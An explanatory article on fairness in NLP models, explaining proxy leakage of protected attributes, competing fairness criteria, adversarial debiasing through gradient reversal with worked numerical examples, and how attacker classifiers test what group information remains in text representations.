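# Adversarial Debiasing and Counterfactual Fairness in NLP Models

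## Three ways to ask whether a text model treats groups equally

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, in tasks such as filtering comments, ranking résumés, translating and answering questions. Almost all of it now relies on models trained on large amounts of text. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) cites earlier research showing that a writer's age, race and gender can be partly predicted from text alone. A model can therefore treat men and women, or Black and White applicants, differently even if its input has no column marked "sex" or "race".

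Adversarial debiasing is a training method that tries to remove information about a person's group from the model's internal summary of a text. Counterfactual fairness is a standard under which the model's decision should be the same as if the person had belonged to another group.

### Inside a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which stated the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. For a passage about patient support and diabetes education, the correct label might be "nurse".

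In such a model, an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a smaller classifier turns those numbers into a label. The simplest encoder only marks which words from a vocabulary occur in the text. Neural encoders also account for word order and context.

A model is trained through repeated small corrections. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each adjustable number in the model increased slightly. The training program shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next examples. This procedure doesn't distinguish a good reason for a label from a merely convenient one, so if the word "she" helps tell nurses from surgeons, the model will learn to rely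 on it.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network that learns in the same way, but mainly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. It can also classify text on request. For example, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave LLMs a résumé and asked for a yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Like an encoder, an LLM has representations, in its case at every layer and for every word or word fragment, so we can ask the same questions about it as about an encoder.

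### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a decision should not depend. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness", the practice of leaving the protected attribute out of the input, because other features usually predict it. These features are called proxies, and text contains many of them.

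First names are the best-known clues to a person's race or gender. In a 2004 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts. Computers can also use names this way. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) filled in missing gender data at the Danish job site Jobindex using a simple table of first names, drawn from about 600,000 users who had stated their gender.

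Dialect is harder to remove from a text than a name because it runs through every sentence. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, a speaker's bad dreams either "be feelin too real" or "feel too real". No text mentioned race, yet the models matched the African American English speakers to less prestigious jobs. The models date from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the result doesn't describe current systems, but dialect can still affect the decisions of any model that reads raw text.

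Amazon trained an experimental recruiting system on a decade of résumés, most of them from men. Fortune (2018), following a Reuters investigation, reported that the system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and gave lower scores to graduates of two women-only colleges. According to the Reuters story in Arab News, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon neutralised those terms, but this did not guarantee that the system would not find others.

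Classifiers can often tell men's résumés from women's even after names and gendered words are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested this in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, drawing on 709,000 real résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They paired men's and women's résumés with similar skills, degrees and experience, so that classifiers could not rely on differences in occupation, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random résumé from one group above a random résumé from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.85 on the full text. Its score fell to 0.78 when names and identifiers were removed, and to 0.75 when words like "waitress" were removed too. Removing hobbies as well made no further difference. A neural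 network scored 0.82 on the same stripped text, and "wellesley", the name of a women's college, was among its strongest clues.

Deleting the 40,000 most predictive words lowered the score to 0.54. But Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the classifier on the edited résumés, and a retrained one might well have scored higher. Their model for predicting callbacks also began to lose accuracy once the deletions pushed the AUROC below about 0.7.

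Some proxies come from the language model that writes a résumé rather than from the applicant. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, combining each profile with 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still recovered the gender of the deleted name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a word for a specialist that the models used more for women. It is formally neutral, so a check for gendered language would have missed it. Not every attribute left such traces, as it was nearly impossible to recover whether the name was German or Turkish.

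A proxy does not always disadvantage the group one might expect. Karvonen and Marks added one line to résumés without names, listing an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured the candidates from the historically Black institutions. As they acknowledge, a college also indicates prestige and region, so the effect is harder to attribute to race alone.

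### Three questions

If deleting the attribute is not enough, we need a way to check what information about it remains and whether that information matters. We can check three quite different things.

**Can the attribute be read from the representation?** A researcher can test this by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the protected attribute from the representations. Leakage is how far the attacker's accuracy exceeds chance. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to classify tweets as positive or negative, using data balanced so that race did not help with the task. An attacker could still predict race correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The race labels were estimated in earlier work from the author's location and vocabulary, so the attacker was probably mostly recognising dialect. Elazar and Goldberg also call the dataset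 an extreme case. Leakage shows only what a model could use, and Leininger and colleagues treat it as a precondition for discrimination and explicitly not as evidence of it.

**Would the output change if only the attribute changed?** This test uses a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ only in the protected attribute they express. The difference between the model's two outputs is the counterfactual gap. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

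Changing only the attribute is harder in a résumé. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history the same, and asked five LLMs to estimate a salary for each version. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, in both of the recruiter roles it played. However, the male versions also had words like "decisive" where the female ones had words like "empathetic", and those words accounted for a good part of the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that swapping the pronouns in a woman's biography does not produce the biography she would have had as a man, since her schooling and career might have gone differently too. The formal definition of counterfactual fairness concerns the harder question of what else would have been different if the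 attribute had been.

**Do the groups' outcomes differ?** Checking this requires the decisions, each person's group and, for some criteria, whether the person deserved the favourable outcome. It doesn't require the representation or any rewritten texts.

*Bias in Bios* covers all three. The results here are for its simplest model, which records only which words occur in a biography. With first names and pronouns deleted, a classifier could still tell men's biographies from women's 65.5% of the time in a balanced sample. With the gendered words left in, swapping them changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of people, and the model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model correctly identified, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would have made an existing imbalance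 worse. Deleting the gendered words shrank such gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, though they stayed large for some occupations.

A model that does well on one check need not do well on the others, as Garg and colleagues explain. Suppose two identity terms appear in very different kinds of comment. A model could judge every real comment correctly, and so have identical error rates for both groups, yet make serious mistakes when someone swaps the terms and creates a sentence unlike any in the data. A model could also give the same answer to both sentences in every swapped pair but be accurate only on the kinds of comment in which one of the groups appears.

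### A résumé screener in numbers

One of the three checks is to compare the groups' outcomes, but there are several ways to do this, and they can give different answers. Suppose an employer uses a text model to choose which applicants to interview. Of 500 applicants, 400 belong to group A and 100 to group B, and we know who is really qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 100 |
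| Qualified applicants | 240 | 40 |
| Unqualified applicants | 160 | 60 |
| Qualified and selected | 180 | 30 |
| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 5 |
| Selection rate, all applicants | 50% | 35% |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 75% | 75% |
| Selection rate among the unqualified | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 90% | 85.7% |

Here Ŷ = 1 means "selected", Y = 1 means "qualified", and G is the group. Hardt and colleagues proposed two of the three criteria in common use, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

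*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The screener selects 200 of 400 in group A and 35 of 100 in group B, so it fails, by 50% to 35%. (US employment practice compares these two rates as a ratio, the impact ratio.)

*Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among those who truly qualify: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1). The screener meets this requirement because it selects 75% of qualified applicants in both groups (180 of 240 in one and 30 of 40 in the other).

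*Equalised odds* also requires equal pass rates for unqualified people in both groups. The screener fails this test because it passes 20 of 160 unqualified people in group A (12.5%) but only 5 of 60 in group B (8.3%).

Most of the gap in selection rates comes from the applicant pool. If the screener accepted unqualified applicants from group B at the same rate as those from group A, group B's selection rate would rise only to 37.5%. The remaining gap of 12.5 points exists because 60% of group A is qualified, compared with 40% of group B. These shares are the groups' base rates, and the difference between them causes most of the problems discussed below.

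### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became public through COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ratings with this equal reliability must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

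Her argument rests on one equation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of positive decisions that are correct, TPR the selection rate among the qualified and FPR the selection rate among the unqualified. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This formula follows from the definitions, so engineering can't change it. It gives a selection rate among the unqualified of 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 12.5% for group A and 0.4/0.6 × 0.143/0.857 × 0.75 = 8.3% for group B, as in the table. Suppose the employer wants 90% of those selected from each group to be qualified, while keeping equal opportunity at 75%. Because the groups have different base rates, group B's rate among the unqualified must then fall to 5.6%, further from group A's 12.5%. If the employer instead raises it to 12.5% to satisfy equalised odds, only 80% of those selected from group B will be qualified.

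Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions: a score of, say, 70% should mean a 70% chance of having the property in each group; people who have the property should receive the same average score in each group; and so should people who lack it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximately meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

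Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds here. If the screener satisfied equalised odds, the two groups' selection rates would differ by (0.6 − 0.4) × (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only when qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be selected, which would make the screener useless.

So someone has to choose. Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity on two grounds. An employer can satisfy it by picking carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect screener, which here would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Both objections are serious, but they depend on the "qualified" labels being accurate. In real data, those labels often record what earlier recruiters did. Parasurama and Sedoc, for instance, trained their screening model to predict who had received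 a callback. If those recruiters were prejudiced, a model that copied them exactly would still score 100% in both groups and pass equal opportunity. The best argument for keeping demographic parity, at least where there is reason to distrust the labels, is that it doesn't depend on them.

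## Training an encoder against an adversary

Deleting names and gendered words from a text leaves proxies for the protected attribute, and no one can list them all in advance. Adversarial debiasing changes the encoder instead of the text. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's representations, while the encoder learns to produce representations that make the adversary fail.

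The technique comes from image recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as computer-generated images, to work on another kind, such as photographs. They trained the network so that a second classifier could not predict the kind of picture from the network's representation of it. Replacing the two kinds of picture with two groups of people turns this into a method for hiding a protected attribute.

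### The objective and the reversed gradient

The adversary and the task classifier, which predicts the label, both read the encoder's representation. Each has its own loss, L_adv and L_task. Training looks for

min (encoder, task classifier) max (adversary) of L_task − λ L_adv.

The adversary maximises this expression by reducing its own loss. The encoder minimises it by reducing the task loss and increasing the adversary's loss. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets the weight given to hiding the group relative to performing the task.

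At each step the training program adjusts the numbers inside each part, written θ, with a step size μ:

- encoder: θ_enc ← θ_enc − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_enc − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_enc)
- task classifier: θ_task ← θ_task − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_task
- adversary: θ_adv ← θ_adv − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_adv

The only difference from ordinary training is the minus sign in front of λ. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make the groups easier to tell apart.

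Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer makes it possible to train an encoder against an adversary using standard software, which minimises a single loss across the whole network. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no trainable parameters. In the forward pass, it leaves the representation unchanged, so the adversary receives the same input as the task classifier. In the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. Minimising L_task + L_adv then trains the encoder to lower the task loss while raising the adversary's loss. A longer treatment, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), instead multiplies the gradient by −1 and weights the adversary's loss by λ, which also scales the adversary's own updates.

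### One update in numbers

A qualified applicant from group B applies to the employer in the previous section. The résumé contains two words in the encoder's vocabulary, "audited" and "netball". In this employer's data, "netball" appears mostly on group B's résumés. The encoder has one number for each word, and both numbers are currently 1, so the representation is (1, 1).

The task classifier multiplies these numbers by 1 and 0.5 and adds the results to get a score of 1.5. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a score s into a probability, so the classifier correctly predicts "qualified" with a probability of 81.8%. The adversary multiplies the same numbers by 0 and 2, gets a score of 2, and correctly predicts "group B" with a probability of 88.1%.

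With the usual loss, the gradient for each number the encoder outputs is the error (the predicted probability minus 1) times the classifier's weight for that number. The step size is 1.

| | "audited" | "netball" |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the task loss | −0.182 | −0.091 |
| Gradient of the adversary's loss | 0 | −0.238 |
| New value with no adversary | 1.182 | 1.091 |
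| New value with reversal, λ = 1 | 1.182 | 0.853 |
| New value if the sign were not reversed | 1.182 | 1.330 |

Ordinary training strengthens both "audited" and "netball", because both help identify this applicant as qualified. With the reversed gradient, training strengthens "audited" just as much but weakens "netball". If the two classifiers stayed the same, the probability of "qualified" would rise to 83.3% and the probability of "group B" would fall to 84.6%.

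But the adversary also updates its multipliers, to 0.119 and 2.119, which brings its prediction back up to 87.5%. The net gain from one round is therefore small, so training needs many rounds.

In this small example, the task raises "netball" by 0.091 and the adversary lowers it by 0.238 × λ, so the encoder would keep strengthening the proxy if λ were below about 0.38.

### An adversary that reads only the prediction

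Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's output instead of its representation. Their adversary receives the prediction (as a probability, so that gradients can pass through it) and tries to work out the group from that alone. They also changed the update. If W stands for the predictor's adjustable numbers, L_P for its loss and L_A for the adversary's, each step moves W against

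∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α ∇L_A,

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to W and α plays the part of λ. The middle term is a projection, the portion of the task gradient that points along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it removes whatever part of the task's step would have changed the adversary's loss.

The projection addresses the "netball" problem. When a feature helps both the task and the adversary, the task's pull can outweigh the reversed gradient, and the predictor then helps the adversary. In the worked example, the projection would cut the task's pull on "netball" from −0.091 to 0, so the value would fall for any α above zero. The last term is still necessary because without it the predictor would never work against the adversary, and Zhang and colleagues expect that the randomness of training would often help the adversary.

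They first tried the method on synthetic data in which the predictor could see the protected attribute. When trained for demographic parity, the predictor gave the attribute a negative weight, which cancelled what another input revealed about it. The model therefore satisfied the criterion by using the attribute rather than ignoring it.

Their language experiment used word embeddings, lists of numbers that each stand for a word, to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to ...". They calculated a "gender direction" among the embeddings from ten pairs of male and female words, and the adversary predicted how far the correct answer lay along it. For "he is to she as doctor is to ...", the model without an adversary ranked "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" highest. With the adversary, the top answers were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed first because it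 was already the nearest word to "doctor" in these embeddings. Gendered analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to she" still worked. These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of words and are little evidence about larger tasks.

The income experiment gives firmer numbers, though it used census records rather than text. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The adversary received both the prediction and the true answer, to push the model towards equalised odds.

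| | Women, no adversary | Men, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted as high | 55.1% | 63.3% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Others predicted as high | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. However, the gaps narrowed mainly because the model identified fewer high-earning men, down from 2,062 to 1,840, while the number of high-earning women it identified rose only from 325 to 327. If the prediction decided who received a loan, women with high incomes would have gained almost nothing. Equalised odds requires only that the groups' rates match, so lowering one group's rate satisfies it as well as raising the other's.

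### What the adversary sees decides the criterion

An adversary given only the representation pushes the model towards demographic parity. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, proved why, and the résumé screener illustrates the reason. Suppose someone sees only the screener's decisions and guesses "group A" for everyone selected and "group B" for everyone else. The guess is right for 50% of group A and 65% of group B. Adding these and subtracting 100% gives 15%, the gap between the groups' selection rates of 50% and 35%.

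Any classifier that selects the groups at different rates can also be used to guess group membership. The best possible adversary's score on this measure is therefore an upper limit on the gap in selection rates for any classifier built on the representation. If that score is zero, every such classifier selects the groups at equal rates.

When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect screener's decisions correlate with group membership, so a plain adversary penalises them. The encoder then has to discard some information about who is qualified.

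If the adversary also receives the true label, the target becomes equalised odds. The representation then helps the adversary only if it reveals the group among people with the same label. In the screener, decisions reveal nothing about the group among qualified people and a little among unqualified people. To target equal opportunity instead, the developer can train the adversary only on qualified people.

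The same inputs have the same effect in Zhang and colleagues' version, but its guarantee covers only the predictor being trained. Madras and colleagues considered an organisation that passes representations to other companies, some careless about fairness and some hostile to it. Training the adversary on the representation extends the guarantee to any classifier those companies build from it, if the adversary was strong enough.

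In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) applied the conditional adversary to text. Their adversary has one component that all labels share and another for each label, such as each of the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*. They compared it with a standard adversary on those biographies and on tweets in African American and Standard American English. The fairness score below is 100 minus the gap in correct recognition between groups. For each method, they chose the fairest model that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on the development data.

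| | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Standard adversary | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Conditional adversary | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| FairBatch (no adversary) | 74.2 | 90.5 | 80.6 | 61.8 |

The conditional adversary beat the standard one on both datasets, though only by a small margin on the biographies. FairBatch, a simpler method that changes how often training draws examples from each group, came close on fairness and kept more accuracy. It is also much easier to train, which makes it a strong alternative. But Han and colleagues found a limit to how far resampling could reduce the gaps, so an adversary may still be worthwhile for a developer willing to give up more accuracy for more fairness.

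### Strength, number and labels

The best λ depends on the data. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) reports that raising λ from 0.01 to about 1 steadily narrowed the gaps between the two dialect groups and also raised accuracy. Above about 16, the model became more biased again. Accuracy rose because the training tweets paired African American English with happy emojis and Standard American English with sad ones, and the test tweets did not. A model that relied less on dialect therefore did better on the test.

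Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with hidden layers of 300 to 8,000 units and found that no single size worked best in every case. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary beat the 300-unit one. The 8,000-unit adversary did best for gender, and the 500-unit one did best for age.

Several adversaries can work together, each starting from different random numbers. With this approach, though, they may all learn the same clues. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty that is large when two adversaries' internal representations overlap and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles, so that neither repeats the other). They compared the versions over ten runs:

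| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Spread of the gap across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 0.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 3.8 |
| Several ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 3.5 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 1.8 |

The true positive rate here corresponds to the selection rate among the qualified. Making the adversaries diverse helped much more than just adding more of them, and using more than three brought little further benefit. But the adversaries did not work as the theory describes, since a new classifier could still predict dialect from the final hidden layer with 84.5% accuracy, against 85.6% without any adversary. The accuracy of predicting dialect from the model's output fell more, from 70.1% to 61.1%. Han and colleagues partly blame their setup, which froze most of the encoder and trained only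 two layers on top.

Training an adversary also requires examples with group labels, which are often expensive or private. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how many are necessary, using the same census data as Zhang and colleagues. They trained the task classifier on all the training data and the adversary on a small subset with group labels. In most cases, training the adversary on 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the gaps between groups.

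The choice of people used to train the adversary mattered a great deal. Men made up 67% of the dataset, and an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women gave fairer and more stable results than one trained on the natural mix, though accuracy fell somewhat. The mix of labels also mattered. Training the adversary only on high earners improved equal opportunity among high earners the most, as the theory predicts. These results come from a small network trained on tabular data, so they don't show that 500 examples would be enough for text.

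### Adversarial Scrubber

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) adds a two-layer network, the scrubber, between the encoder and the two classifiers. The encoder is BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions wrong, whereas the scrubber's main loss trains it to make those predictions uncertain, with probability spread evenly over the groups.

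The difference matters most when there are two groups, because an adversary that is always wrong still separates them perfectly, with the labels swapped. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a second loss that penalised any probability the adversary assigned to the correct group. With two groups, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, and a new classifier could still recover the attribute. They kept this second loss only for the one dataset with three gender labels.

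They tested the system on eight datasets, one of them with two attributes. The scores are F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The aim is a score near chance for the attribute.

| Dataset and attribute | Chance | Attribute, no adversary | Attribute, scrubbed | Task, no adversary | Task, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
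| Funpedia, gender | 33.3 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 92.8 | 90.2 |
| Wizard, gender | 50.0 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 85.1 | 93.2 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 50.0 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| LIGHT, gender | 50.0 | 75.3 | 52.8 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| OpenSub, gender | 50.0 | 70.2 | 40.7 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Biographies, gender | 50.0 | 62.3 | 57.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DIAL tweets, race | 50.0 | 81.7 | 58.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| PAN16 tweets, gender | 50.0 | 68.6 | 48.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
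| PAN16 tweets, age | 50.0 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 89.2 |

The first five datasets are dialogues, where the task was to classify sentiment and the attribute was the gender of the person under discussion. Most of the results are good, and task performance usually fell little. Race in the DIAL tweets was the hardest case. Task performance fell by four points, and race could still be predicted well above chance. The biography results are somewhat suspect because a score of 99.9 for predicting 28 occupations is far above the accuracy of about 80% that Han and colleagues reached. The text may have stated the occupation. With two adversaries at once, the scrubber reduced the scores for predicting age and gender in the PAN16 tweets to about 54 each, with no loss on the task.

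Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also proved that, if their system converges, it does not reveal the attribute. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the adversary reaches the best possible accuracy and that its loss is convex in its own parameters, meaning that every local minimum is as low as the loss can go. Zhang and colleagues' convergence result rests on similar conditions, which they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet. Both proofs describe where training would settle if it converged, without showing that it will, and the score of 58.2 for race suggests that real training can stop somewhere else.

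### How training fails

If λ is too large, the encoder overshoots. In the worked example, a λ of 10 would send "netball" from 1 to −1.29. The adversary would then give "group B" a probability of only 7%, even though the word would mark the group more strongly than before, with the sign reversed. The adversary soon learns the new sign, the encoder flips it back, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. This oscillation makes adversarial training unreliable. Zhang and colleagues call the method "touchy" and report that the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

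Their model kept settling closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, and they found a partial remedy. They increased α with the square root of the number of training steps and made the predictor's step size inversely proportional to that number. The adversary's pressure rose gradually relative to the task, while the updates still became small enough for training to settle.

Too much adversarial pressure can also keep the model from learning its task. When Elazar and Goldberg set λ to 5 while hiding race, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. With five adversaries, the task classifier learned nothing for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned at all. Results can still vary widely at less extreme settings. In Han and colleagues' 2022 tweet experiment, models trained against the standard adversary averaged 68.1% accuracy, with a standard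 deviation of 10 points across five runs that differed only in random seed. The conditional adversary reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points.

An adversary can also be too weak to affect the encoder. If both of its multipliers in the worked example were 0, it would give every applicant a 50% chance of belonging to group B. Its gradient for the encoder would then be zero, and "netball" would grow as in ordinary training. Developers therefore often train the adversary more than the rest of the model. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) trained its adversary for 60 passes through the data for each pass by the main model.

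When the adversary guesses at chance during training, its accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder has succeeded or the adversary is weak. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had fallen to 49% accuracy when a new attacker could still identify race 56% of the time.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Adversarial training is still used for language models, mostly in classifiers and in small networks built on embeddings. It is no longer the obvious first choice, because simpler methods have matched or beaten it in some direct comparisons.

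The most informative recent test concerns hiring. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*) trained networks to score 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, using nine embedding models, including two from OpenAI. They deliberately trained on scores biased against women and used a separate set of unbiased scores to identify the 100 best candidates in the test data. They then calculated the share of the men and the share of the women among those 100 who also reached the model's own top 100, and averaged the gap between the two shares over the nine embedding models.

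| | No adversary | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 54 points | 31 points |
| Biographies without names, pronouns and titles | 16 points | 19 points |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the gap for every embedding model. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the share of the best women who reached the top 100 rose from 35% to 69%, while the men's share stayed at 90%. So the levelling down in the census experiment is not inevitable. But deleting the obvious gender markers worked better than the adversary. After those markers were deleted, adding the adversary narrowed the gap for five embedding models and widened it for four.

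The difference between 16 and 19 points is weak evidence, because the best 100 included only about 50 men and 50 women, so one person shifts a rate by two points. Real résumés also contain messier proxies than synthetic ones. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend adding adversarial training to text cleaning, but their results support this only where the cleaning is incomplete.

Others have combined the two approaches or added further training goals. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, built résumé scorers on BERT and RoBERTa. They tried both an adversary and a procedure that repeatedly finds and deletes the words through which bias enters the score, and report that their approach kept the scorers from reproducing the bias in the data. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*,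 used gradient reversal in a hate-speech classifier to hide which group a post was about. They wanted the words behind each decision to match the words human annotators had marked, equally well for every group. Raising λ reduced the differences between groups but modestly lowered performance on the task. But they also trained the model directly on the annotators' marks, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the adversary alone.

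Gradient reversal is better established in speech processing, where the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes it as the foundational adversarial strategy within the largest category of fairness methods. It has also spread beyond language, with *FairITR* (2026) using an adversary on a hidden layer to stop rules for assigning treatments from depending on a sensitive attribute.

The alternatives avoid training two networks against each other and having to keep them in balance. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) adds the difference in loss between groups with the same label to the training objective. The package *FairLangProc* (2025) offers adapters, small extra layers that developers can train on text in which every group appears equally often. Concept erasure edits the representation, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026)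 offers theoretical guarantees for it under stated conditions.

Adversarial training also requires a network that the user can train. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could use OpenAI's embeddings because they trained their own network on top of them and reversed the gradient there. An employer who sends résumés to a commercial chatbot and asks for a yes or no has no such network and cannot pass a gradient back into the chatbot.

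## Checking what an attacker can still recover

The adversary's accuracy during training is a poor test of debiasing because the encoder changes at every step, undermining what the adversary has just learned. An attacker starts after the encoder is frozen, so it can train until it stops improving.

Elazar and Goldberg point out that earlier work on private text representations had reported only the adversary's accuracy. Their attacker predicted race more accurately than their adversary, although both had the same architecture and used the same tweets.

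### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary, here a list of 300 numbers. They trained it on about 160,000 tweets to do one of two tasks. The sentiment task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and the mention task was to predict whether it had named another user. They deleted the emojis and usernames before training. The gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users and came largely from their LinkedIn profiles, and age was split into two groups at 35. The data were balanced, so guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute.

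| Task and attribute | Encoder trained to predict the attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

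The adversary finished near 50% in all four cases. Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage in the sentiment task but very little of the gender leakage.

The attacker did even better on new text, identifying race 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Attackers could also recover race from the tweets used in that training. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%.

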